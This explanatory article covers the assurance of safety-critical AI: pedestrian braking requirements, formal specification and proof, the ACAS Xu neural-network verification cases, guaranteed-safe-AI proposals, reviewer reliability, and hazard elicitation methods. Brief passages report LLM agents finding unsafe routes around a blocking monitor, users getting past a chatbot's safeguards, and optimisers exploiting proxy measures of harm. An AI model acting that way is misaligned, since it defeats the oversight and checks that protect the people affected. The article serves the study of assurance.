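# Human review and the elicitation of specifications from stakeholders in assuring safety-critical AI

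## How safety-critical AI is assured and where people come in

Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants do this by writing down what a system must do and then gathering evidence that it does so. AI complicates both steps because a modern AI component learns its behaviour from examples. No engineer writes that behaviour down, and most of the evidence about it comes from tests. A mathematical proof can show whether a system meets a written description, but people have to supply the description. People also judge whether the description, the trained system and the safety argument are good enough.

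### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when the car is about to hit someone and the driver has not reacted. In 2019, motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 6,272 pedestrians, 17 percent of all road deaths. These figures come from *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule in which the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made the function compulsory on new cars and light trucks.

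*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a small system of this kind that has an unusually complete public record. SMIRK is a pedestrian braking system that a group of Swedish research institutes and engineering firms built over two years. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

At a workshop early in the project, the partners identified two hazards. The car might fail to detect a pedestrian and not brake, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. Participants rated both as potentially fatal. They judged a missed pedestrian to be highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and ghost braking to be almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

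A workshop like this is a form of elicitation, which means getting stakeholders to state requirements, assumptions and acceptable risks that they may never have written down. A stakeholder is anyone who uses, operates or regulates the system, or is affected by it, which includes pedestrians as well as drivers.

SMIRK's main requirement is that the car shall start emergency braking "if and only if" it is about to hit a pedestrian. The "if" is there to prevent missed pedestrians and the "only if" to prevent ghost braking. The team then made each half more precise. Whenever the radar estimates that a collision is less than 4 seconds away, the pedestrian-recognition software must identify the pedestrian. It must also reject images that do not resemble those it was trained on. The requirements include numerical targets, such as 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres and no more than 7 percent of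 pedestrians missed within 50 metres.

The 4-second threshold came from an earlier research system, and the team checked it against braking distances at different speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in 4 seconds. The 93 percent figure came from a worked example in published guidance, and the team then confirmed that SMIRK could reach it. The 7 percent miss rate this allows is less alarming alongside another target, which requires that in 99 percent of sequences the software miss a pedestrian in no more than one of five consecutive images. The camera delivers ten images a second, so one missed image means a delay of a tenth of a second, and somebody still had to judge whether that was tolerable.

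The team also fixed the conditions under which all this applies, called the operational design domain. For SMIRK, these are a single-lane country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line. The designers did not intend SMIRK to work for someone sitting or lying on the road.

Reviewers from the partner organisations then read the requirements document on their own and met two weeks later to compare findings. Their review led to two new requirements: the software must recognise pedestrians of any size, and it must recognise them regardless of appearance.

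For training and testing, the simulator generated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. In the finished system, the radar detects an object and ordinary code calculates the time to collision. If that is under 4 seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes.

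### Why a learned component is harder to assure

A system is safety-critical when its errors can cause harm that nobody can undo or ignore. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) contrasts a self-driving car with a smart camera, whose owner can delete the occasional blurred photograph. The same pedestrian detector could be used in either product, so its safety depends on how it is used, and an accuracy score alone cannot establish it. The method in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea, that a safety claim holds only for a given system, role, environment and set of hazards.

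SMIRK contains both kinds of software. An engineer can read the code that calculates time to collision from relative speeds, compare it with the requirement and find mistakes. The neural network has no such lines to read. Paterson and colleagues write that developers of learned components replace detailed software specifications with representative data.

They do so because the detailed specification is hard to write. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. An engineer who substitutes "person" then has to define that word, and finds "human", which also needs a definition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that definitions written in logic have the same problem. A formula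 that defines a pedestrian in terms of other concepts needs definitions of those concepts too, and nobody can state them in terms of pixels.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that the specification of a pedestrian detector cover pose, movement and activity, along with lighting, clothing, crowding and how much of the body is hidden. Such a list helps developers know what variety to look for, but a computer can't use it to determine which images contain a pedestrian.

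The examples therefore define what the network should do, and the white paper concludes that engineers must treat the data set as part of the specification. This specification is full of gaps. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) calculates that a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million values. No collection of images covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Developers rely on the network to behave sensibly on inputs outside the data set, but sometimes it has learned the wrong pattern. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to depend on snow in the background.

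Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole car rather than that of the learned component. For example, they can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object, which is easy to state without mentioning neural networks. This is a reasonable way to avoid defining "pedestrian", and it works well for the "if" half of SMIRK's requirement. The "only if" half still needs a definition, because the team counted emergency braking for a traffic cone as a fault, and nobody can state that fault without distinguishing cones from people.

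### From requirement to proof

A requirement states what must be true in the world for the system to count as safe or useful. For example, a self-driving car must not run people over, and it must not brake without reason. A specification states precisely how the system must behave, so that engineers can test the system or prove that it meets the specification. Formalisation is the translation of a requirement from ordinary language into logic or another language that a machine can check.

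For behaviour over time the usual choice is temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, eventually or within a time limit be true. The "if" half of the braking requirement might read:

G (c → F≤1 b)

Here c means "a pedestrian is on a collision course less than 4 seconds away" and b means "the brakes are on". The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". F≤1 means "at some moment within the next second", and G, for "globally", means "at every moment of the drive". The whole line means that whenever a pedestrian is on a collision course less than 4 seconds away, the brakes come on within one second. The one-second limit is illustrative. A property in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) has the same form. It requires the car's speed to fall to zero within 3 seconds whenever the traffic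 light is red.

A car that never released its brakes would satisfy this formula. The "only if" half needs a second formula, but the obvious candidate, G (b → c), is too strict. It means that whenever the brakes are on, a pedestrian is on a collision course less than 4 seconds away. As the car slows down, the time to collision rises back above 4 seconds, c becomes false, and the car would have to release its brakes to satisfy the formula. One word in the English sentence avoids this problem by restricting only when the car may start to brake. Such mistakes are easy to make when formalising a requirement, and somebody has to notice them.

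Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Engineers can do it by testing, for instance by counting how many pedestrians SMIRK misses within 50 metres. Formal verification is stronger: a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a model of the system meets its specification. Seshia and colleagues describe three inputs, namely a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The tool answers yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. (They also apply the term to methods that search for such runs in simulation without proving that none exist. In the narrower sense used here, that is testing.)

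The environment model, sometimes called a world model, is the formal description of the surroundings that the proof assumes. SMIRK's time-to-collision calculation contains a small one. It assumes that the car and the pedestrian will keep their current speed and direction, so it does not cover a child who turns back halfway across the road.

Validation is checking that the specification and the system are what stakeholders need. The National Academies distinguish it from verification, which is checking that the system was built correctly, whereas validation is checking that the right system was built. SMIRK could meet all its targets and still drive over a person who has collapsed on the road, because its specification covers only upright pedestrians. It could also meet them and help prevent few of the deaths that prompted the US rule, since 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark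 and SMIRK is specified for clear daylight. Its developers chose these narrow limits to make a complete demonstration possible. If a carmaker sold the same system with the same specification, that would be a validation failure, and verification would not reveal it.

Ashmore and colleagues point out that machine learning uses the word "validation" differently, to mean repeatedly evaluating a model during training to tune it.

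Work on a proof can reveal a validation problem. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) worked on a published case study of a highway car with a neural-network controller. They wrote a mathematical model of driving in a single lane with cars ahead or behind, and proved that in this model the car never collides, however long the trip. The proof is about the model and does not show that the trained network drives safely. When they applied the model to the case study, they found inconsistencies between its written specification and its simulator. They tried to repair these and found numerous counterexamples that pointed to faults in the simulated training environment.

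Regulators also have to write specifications, and NHTSA replaced the word "pedestrian" with a test mannequin. Its automatic emergency braking rule requires a car to avoid touching the mannequin in a set of prescribed scenarios, in daylight and in darkness, and to pass tests for false activation. Anyone with a test track can check compliance, but validation requires judging whether the mannequin and scenarios are good stand-ins for people on roads. The draft rule drew more than 1,000 comments. For the scenario in which parked vehicles hide the pedestrian, it omitted the distance between the mannequin and the farthest vehicle, which the final rule supplied. The final rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. In November 2026 the agency proposed extending the deadline to September 2031, reporting in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate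 by Two Years* that current systems have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

### The safety case and the people around it

All this material goes into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. In the braking example, a claim might be that the software recognises children as reliably as adults. The evidence would be test results on a child figure that the developers kept out of training, and the argument would be that this figure is representative of children on country roads.

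A reviewer who knows SMIRK's data could object that every child in the simulator's catalogue is a boy. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. SMIRK's safety case, which follows a published process called AMLAS, relies on 34 documents and data sets, though it covers only one component on an empty road. Lee and colleagues expect general-purpose AI models to be harder to assure, because developers discover what these models can do only after training them, and a supplier may change the model after the review.

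People take part in this process at five points, and the tasks differ enough that skill at one is little evidence of skill at another.

| Task | In the braking example | What a mistake looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Stating requirements | Experts on driving and road crashes say when the car must brake and when it must not | Nobody mentions people lying on the road |
| Reading specifications | An engineer judges whether a formula or a numerical target expresses the requirement | The engineer approves the formula that forbids the car to go on braking |
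| Inspecting the trained model | An analyst looks for what the detector depends on | The analyst overlooks that it responds to the green field behind the figure |
| Checking outputs in use | The driver watches the road and brakes when the system does not | The driver takes the system's silence to mean that the road is clear |
| Reviewing the safety case | An assessor looks for gaps between the claims and the evidence | The assessor accepts tests on boys as evidence about all children |

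Model inspection means examining a trained model's structure, explanations or behaviour to find faults. SMIRK's networks do not explain their outputs, so an inspector would have to work mainly from behaviour. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, is a known hazard when people check outputs in use. It matters for the workshop's ratings because the participants rated a missed pedestrian as controllable on the grounds that the driver can brake, which assumes the driver is still paying attention.

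Controlled experiments can measure a detection rate, the share of real faults that a reviewer catches, because the experimenters know which faults are there. However, the participants and systems are often simpler than those in industry. Interviews, surveys and studies of real reviews show how practitioners work under real conditions, but they usually don't count the faults that practitioners miss. Accident investigations can trace one missed fault through a whole organisation, but because they start from failures, they cannot show how often the same checks succeed.

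## Theory: what a formal proof leaves to people, and what a fallible check adds

People want to know whether a system will do the right thing in the world, and a proof that its software meets its specification is only part of the argument that it will. The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the rest of that argument in the 1990s. Their examples were lift controllers and telephone systems, but the argument applies equally to learned systems.

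### The argument a proof belongs to

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates the machine (the computer and software that engineers build) from the environment (the part of the world where people will notice the machine's effects). A lift's environment includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. Customers want the lift to come when they press the button, and do not care what happens inside the computer. Zave writes in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

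The software has no direct contact with most of that environment. It can switch the lift motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, but it cannot observe the position of the car between sensors. Jackson therefore uses three descriptions:

- R, the requirement, is a condition in the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
- E, the environment assertion, is what holds in the environment whatever the machine does.
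- S, the specification, is how the machine must behave, stated only in terms of the signals that pass between it and the environment.

The three must fit together like this:

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from the statements on its left. If the environment is as E describes and the machine behaves as S requires, then R must hold, and deducing this requires no further knowledge of the environment.

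Suppose R is that a rising lift stops level with the floor. Jackson's E includes two facts: the floor sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. S is the rule "switch the motor off when the sensor comes on". The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip. The software still satisfies S, and a proof that it does is still valid, but the lift fails because E is no longer true.

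A computer can check that the program satisfies S. It can also check that R follows from E and S, if someone has written all three in a formal language. It cannot establish that E is true, which takes measurement and knowledge of lifts, or that R is what passengers need.

For pedestrian braking, R concerns people and cars, while S can refer only to radar returns, pixels and brake commands. E has to connect them by stating which patterns of pixels mean that a person is in front of the car. Developers have only labelled images in place of that statement, so the deduction from E and S to R has a gap at the learned component.

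Even when engineers can write E down, it is hard to get right. Jackson warns that any general statement about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions. E must also describe the world as it will be after the system is installed, and a new system changes people's habits in ways that are hard to predict. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list the variables that matter. A model loose enough to allow for everything would produce too many false alarms for verification to be useful. Seshia and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs, so that it can react when one fails. For example, a lift could measure how far it coasts. This doesn't help with assumptions that nobody thought to state.

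### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype became the standard test case for proofs about neural networks. The system uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to produce one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no action needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that this raised concerns about fitting the table into certified aircraft hardware, and that researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing cannot cover every input to a network.

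*Reluplex* describes a tool that can cover every input within a stated range, and its developers used it to check ten properties. One of them is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In formal terms, the property covers inputs that satisfy

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the intruder's direction and ψ its heading, both in radians relative to the drone's heading, and the last two are the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second. Somebody had to choose the numbers that define "directly ahead" as "within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead" and exclude an intruder 2,000 feet away from the property.

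The proof works by searching for an input that breaks the property. Each neuron in these networks passes on a positive input and otherwise outputs zero. Once the tool fixes which of the two each neuron does, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. With 300 neurons there are 2 to the power of 300 combinations, far too many to try, so the tool splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Its developers often found that after it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the possible ranges of the remaining values determined what all the other neurons did. If the search rules out every case, no input breaks the property, although the developers do not claim complete certainty because the implementation rounds its arithmetic. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the technique to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

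The head-on property held for all 42 networks that the developers tested. However, it requires only that the network advise some turn, so a network that always turned the drone towards the intruder would satisfy it.

Two other properties failed, and people treated the failures in opposite ways. The first requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. The tool found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The developers report that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The second requires a particular network to either repeat "weak left" or give "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The tool found a counterexample, and the plan was to retrain the network. In both cases the tool produced an input that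 breaks the property, and people had to decide whether the network or the property was at fault.

None of the ten properties is about collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the property that matters, that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. This required equations for how aircraft move, because each advisory changes the situation in which the networks give the next one. Their assumptions favored the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method still found near collisions, usually in under a minute.

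In one of them, the drone is already moving clear of an intruder that is catching up from behind, and the system turns it back into the intruder's path. Random simulation would rarely reveal such cases. When the aircraft were also converging in altitude, it produced about one near collision in every 21 million encounters. Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid, with drones flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. In the original system, they found a near collision at 964 feet per second.

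In Jackson's notation, the ten properties were parts of the specification (S), the equations of motion described the environment (E), and the requirement (R) did not follow from S and E. Researchers had formal results about the networks for five years before anyone checked whether R followed across the full range of operating conditions.

The case also leaves open whether R should allow a system to cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the tail chase. Developers usually judge these systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations, and a system can do well on that measure while still causing such collisions. Regulators and people under the flight path may reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable, and more verification would not resolve their disagreement.

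### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance to much more capable systems. They argue that testing cannot justify high confidence in an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose instead to use an environment model, a safety specification and a verifier that supplies a proof, or at least a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

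Their safety specification describes acceptable effects in the world, so it corresponds to Jackson's R, not his S. The verifier therefore has to cover the whole step from the system's outputs to their consequences, which the first ACAS Xu results did not cover. People remain responsible for the environment model and the safety specification, and the proof does not detect errors in either.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the environment model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system takes n steps, then a proof within the model justifies believing that the system will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees a probability of only about 37 percent. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof does not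 establish that, and someone has to estimate ε.

They also grade safety specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The middle column below gives their definitions, and the right column gives checks that follow from those definitions.

| Level | Safety specification | What people would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing to check |
| 1 | A pool of human judges rates the system by intuition | The system's behaviour, directly |
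| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | Whether the AI system reads the words as intended |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of a few manageable properties | Whether each formula is right, and which hazards have no formula |
| 4 | Logic whose basic terms are tied to the world by neural networks | The formulas, and whether the networks learned the right concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts written by AI, each audited by people | Every part, and the way the parts combine |
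| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | The same as at level 3, on a much larger scale |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context | Whether anything is missing |

The ACAS Xu properties are at level 3. A formula about pedestrians that relies on a trained detector to define "pedestrian" would be at level 4. Every level above 0 still requires human judgement, and people have more to read at the higher levels.

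The main objection is that nobody can state open-ended harms formally. Dalrymple and colleagues set out much of this objection themselves, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts about the person and the situation that the environment model would have to be enormously detailed. Requiring that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can reliably read beliefs out of an opaque model. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system optimising for that measure will tend to find cases where it doesn't match real harm.

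Their replies are strongest for narrow tasks. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens needs no general definition of harm, although biologists still have to list the pathogens. Developers can also use conservative rules that forbid more than necessary. The replies are weaker for general-purpose systems. One is that every approach to AI safety needs some statement of what the system should aim for, which is true but does not make the statement easier to write. Another is that AI can help by criticising draft specifications and producing cases on which two drafts disagree. This could make review more productive, but somebody still has to decide which draft is right in each case.

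Early evidence from AI agents, language models that take actions through software tools, supports the objection. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. In one study they describe, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. As with ACAS Xu, rules about single actions did not ensure a safe outcome. Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest certainty rating, so the exact figures may not hold up.

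### Proofs become cheap

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, runs the Safeguarded AI programme. When ARIA set out its plans in early 2024, it hoped to show that advanced AI could do economically useful work under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

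ARIA has since changed the programme, and its programme director, Ammann, explained why in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the agency cancelled the programme's machine-learning part and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

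Ammann also predicts that as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to audit most carefully. This is a funder's forecast, not a research finding, but ARIA has funded work on it. One strand of the programme covers tools that help stakeholders state their goals and assumptions and help reviewers find hidden assumptions. Another covers how affected groups should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

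Events since then support the first half of the forecast, that proofs will become plentiful. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The two companies used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, and the work uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days.

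People could not read proofs of this length, but they don't need to. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it does not matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step and the system has to try again. People still have to trust the checker and read the statement it checked. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to read because it fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries.

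The software project also started from unusually simple specifications. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs unexpected inputs to try to make them crash. Each of its tests already implies a property worth proving, which is that no input will crash the program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, and use a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip and operating system. Nobody had to interview users to identify the no-crash property. An image library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy it as long as the library didn't crash. The project is strong evidence that proof is no longer the laborious step, but it provides little evidence about how much work it takes to write specifications that depend on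 what particular stakeholders need.

### Where errors survive verification

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports a search for bugs in three distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work together as one. Each system came with a machine-checked proof, but code review and testing found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to users.

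They found no bugs in the protocols, the coordination rules that the developers had proved correct. Most of the bugs arose where verified code relied on something unverified, such as the network or the file system, that did not behave as the proof assumed. The rest were in the specifications or the verification tools. Three research prototypes cannot show how common such errors are in general, but the pattern fits Jackson's account well, because the proofs worked and most of the faults were in E.

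A formal proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. But Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

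### What a reviewer's approval is worth

People therefore have to review assumptions and specifications, and they make mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much their approval should count.

Suppose that 20 percent of specifications have a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 49 percent of the flawed ones, so they approve the other 51 percent, and they accept 74 percent of the sound ones. Both rates come from a controlled experiment on people judging formal specifications, while the 20 percent is only an illustration. Out of 1,000 specifications, 200 are flawed and reviewers approve 102 of them. The other 800 are sound and reviewers approve 592. That makes 694 approvals, of which 102 are mistakes:

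P(flawed | approved) = 102 / (102 + 592) ≈ 15%

One approval has lowered the chance that the specification is flawed from 20 percent to about 15 percent. If engineers then prove that the software meets the specification, that chance is still about 15 percent, even if the proof is perfect.

A rejection is also weak evidence of a flaw. Reviewers reject 98 of the flawed specifications and 208 of the sound ones, so about two-thirds of rejections are false alarms. A team that learns this from experience may start to dismiss objections, including correct ones.

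A second approval helps if the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's. The second reviewer then approves about 52 of the 102 remaining flawed specifications (51 percent) and about 438 of the 592 sound ones (74 percent), so the chance that an approved specification is flawed falls to about 11 percent. Each further approval multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.51/0.74, or about 0.69. At that rate, bringing the chance below 1 percent would take nine approvals in a row, and only about 7 percent of sound specifications would receive all nine.

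If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the second approval is certain to follow the first and adds nothing. Real reviewers are somewhere between this and full independence, and reviewing separately is not enough to make them independent. Suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to anyone with the usual training. A specification with such a flaw looks sound, so reviewers approve it 74 percent of the time. They approve 28 percent of the other flawed specifications, which keeps the average at 51 percent.

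| Approvals in a row | Independent mistakes | Half of flaws invisible to all | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 5 | 4% | 11% | 15% |

If reviewers share a blind spot, the chance of a flaw never falls below 11 percent, however many of them approve the specification. The early reviews remove the visible flaws, and after that reviewers are no more likely to approve a sound specification than one with an invisible flaw. Independence matters for redundant equipment too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n times, they fail together at most once in n² times, but only if their failures are independent.

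Better reviewing reduces the chance of a flaw more than extra approvals do. If a single reviewer caught 90 percent of flawed specifications and still accepted 74 percent of sound ones, one approval would bring the chance of a flaw down to about 3 percent, lower than five independent approvals at the original rates. The share of specifications that are flawed before review matters just as much. If half were flawed, an approval at the original rates would still leave a 41 percent chance of a flaw, and if only one in twenty were flawed, it would leave about 3.5 percent. An organisation that does not know how often its specifications are wrong, or how often its reviewers catch the faults, cannot say how likely an approved specification is to be flawed.

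## Documented methods for drawing requirements from domain experts

How far anyone can trust an approved specification depends on how many specifications were flawed before review. Engineers can lower that number by getting better information from domain experts, and safety engineering has well-documented methods for this. AMLAS, the process behind SMIRK's safety case, connects these methods to the development of a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS and describe each of its activities in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021).

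### What goes into AMLAS and what comes out

AMLAS has six stages. The first two concern requirements, and the others cover data, training, verification and deployment.

| Stage | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of its surroundings, its design and the learned component | Safety requirements for the learned component; an argument that justifies the scope |
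| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; the descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Requirements that developers can measure on a model; validation results; an argument that the original intent has survived |

For a car approaching a crossing, stage 1 might produce the requirement that the detector identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. In stage 2 this becomes a requirement about images, for example that the box the software draws round a pedestrian be at most 10 percent larger than necessary.

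AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as an input. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts or regulations to supply them, and the stage 1 argument assumes they are right. Most elicitation therefore happens before AMLAS begins. Developers who discover a new way for the model to fail must report it to the people analysing the whole system, but nothing in the first two stages guarantees developers will discover a hazard the experts overlooked.

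Hawkins and colleagues also explain why experts have to specify more than they are used to. Society leaves vague standards such as "drive carefully" to the judgement of a qualified driver, but when a machine takes over, somebody has to turn those standards into numbers at the design stage.

### Finding the right people

A team starts by listing who could be harmed, who will operate the system and who knows how it might go wrong. For a pedestrian braking system such as SMIRK, the list would include drivers, crash investigators, brake engineers and organisations of disabled people. SMIRK's reviewers all worked in automotive research and development. Such a group knows a great deal about cameras and brakes but may not know how a wheelchair user gets along a country road without a pavement.

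Interviews can produce requirements that engineers would be unlikely to think of. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* gives the example of an autonomous pump that delivers drugs in intensive care. Input from clinicians might lead to requirements that staff keep practising their core skills so that they can take over, that they can override the pump, and that it does not overload them with alerts. None of these concerns the accuracy of the software that sets the dose. The guidance recommends interviews or simulations, though not as the only method. Watching people work is a useful addition because experts often forget to mention what they do automatically. (Practitioners report many difficulties with such conversations, and researchers have begun to test AI interviewers.)

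Paterson and colleagues describe a harder case, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers together defined unsafe treatment scenarios, then determined how the software's advice could contribute to each. The work was difficult because both sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain.

### Searching for hazards with HAZOP and STPA

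HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team takes each part of a design and combines its properties with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". In a chemical plant, pairing "no" with "flow" leads the team to ask what could block a pipe and what would happen next. For the signal from SMIRK's detector to its brakes, "no" could mean a missed pedestrian and "other than" could mean braking for a cone.

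CV-HAZOP is a ready-made checklist of this kind for computer vision, covering light sources, the air between object and camera, the object, the camera and the algorithm. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used it to decide which image changes matter for safety. They included blur, for example, because one entry concerns the camera's focus. They kept 954 of the 1,470 entries and dropped those that a change to a single image cannot represent. Such a long checklist makes it harder to forget fog or glare, but people still have to work out what each entry means for their own system.

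STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, was Nancy Leveson's answer at MIT to accidents in which every component works as designed. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, it considers four ways in which the action could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe action | In the braking example |
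|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No braking for a person lying on the road |
| Given when it creates a hazard | Hard braking for a cone with a lorry close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking begins when the person is 15 metres away |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release while the person is still in front |

Finally, the team looks for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action. The diagram shows the driver as a second controller, so the team has to ask whether drivers will brake later once they rely on the system. The SMIRK workshop rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, and the answer could change that rating.

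### From acceptable risk to a detection distance

The team must then decide how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the new system with an existing one, consulting standards, and asking stakeholders who understand the setting. Paterson and colleagues show how to turn this judgement into a number for a car that must recognise stop signs. The team decides how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparing it with a careful and competent driver. Dividing that figure by the number of signs on a typical 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the rest of the car's software then determine how often the detector must be right. In their example, it must detect the sign in 95 percent of images within 80 metres.

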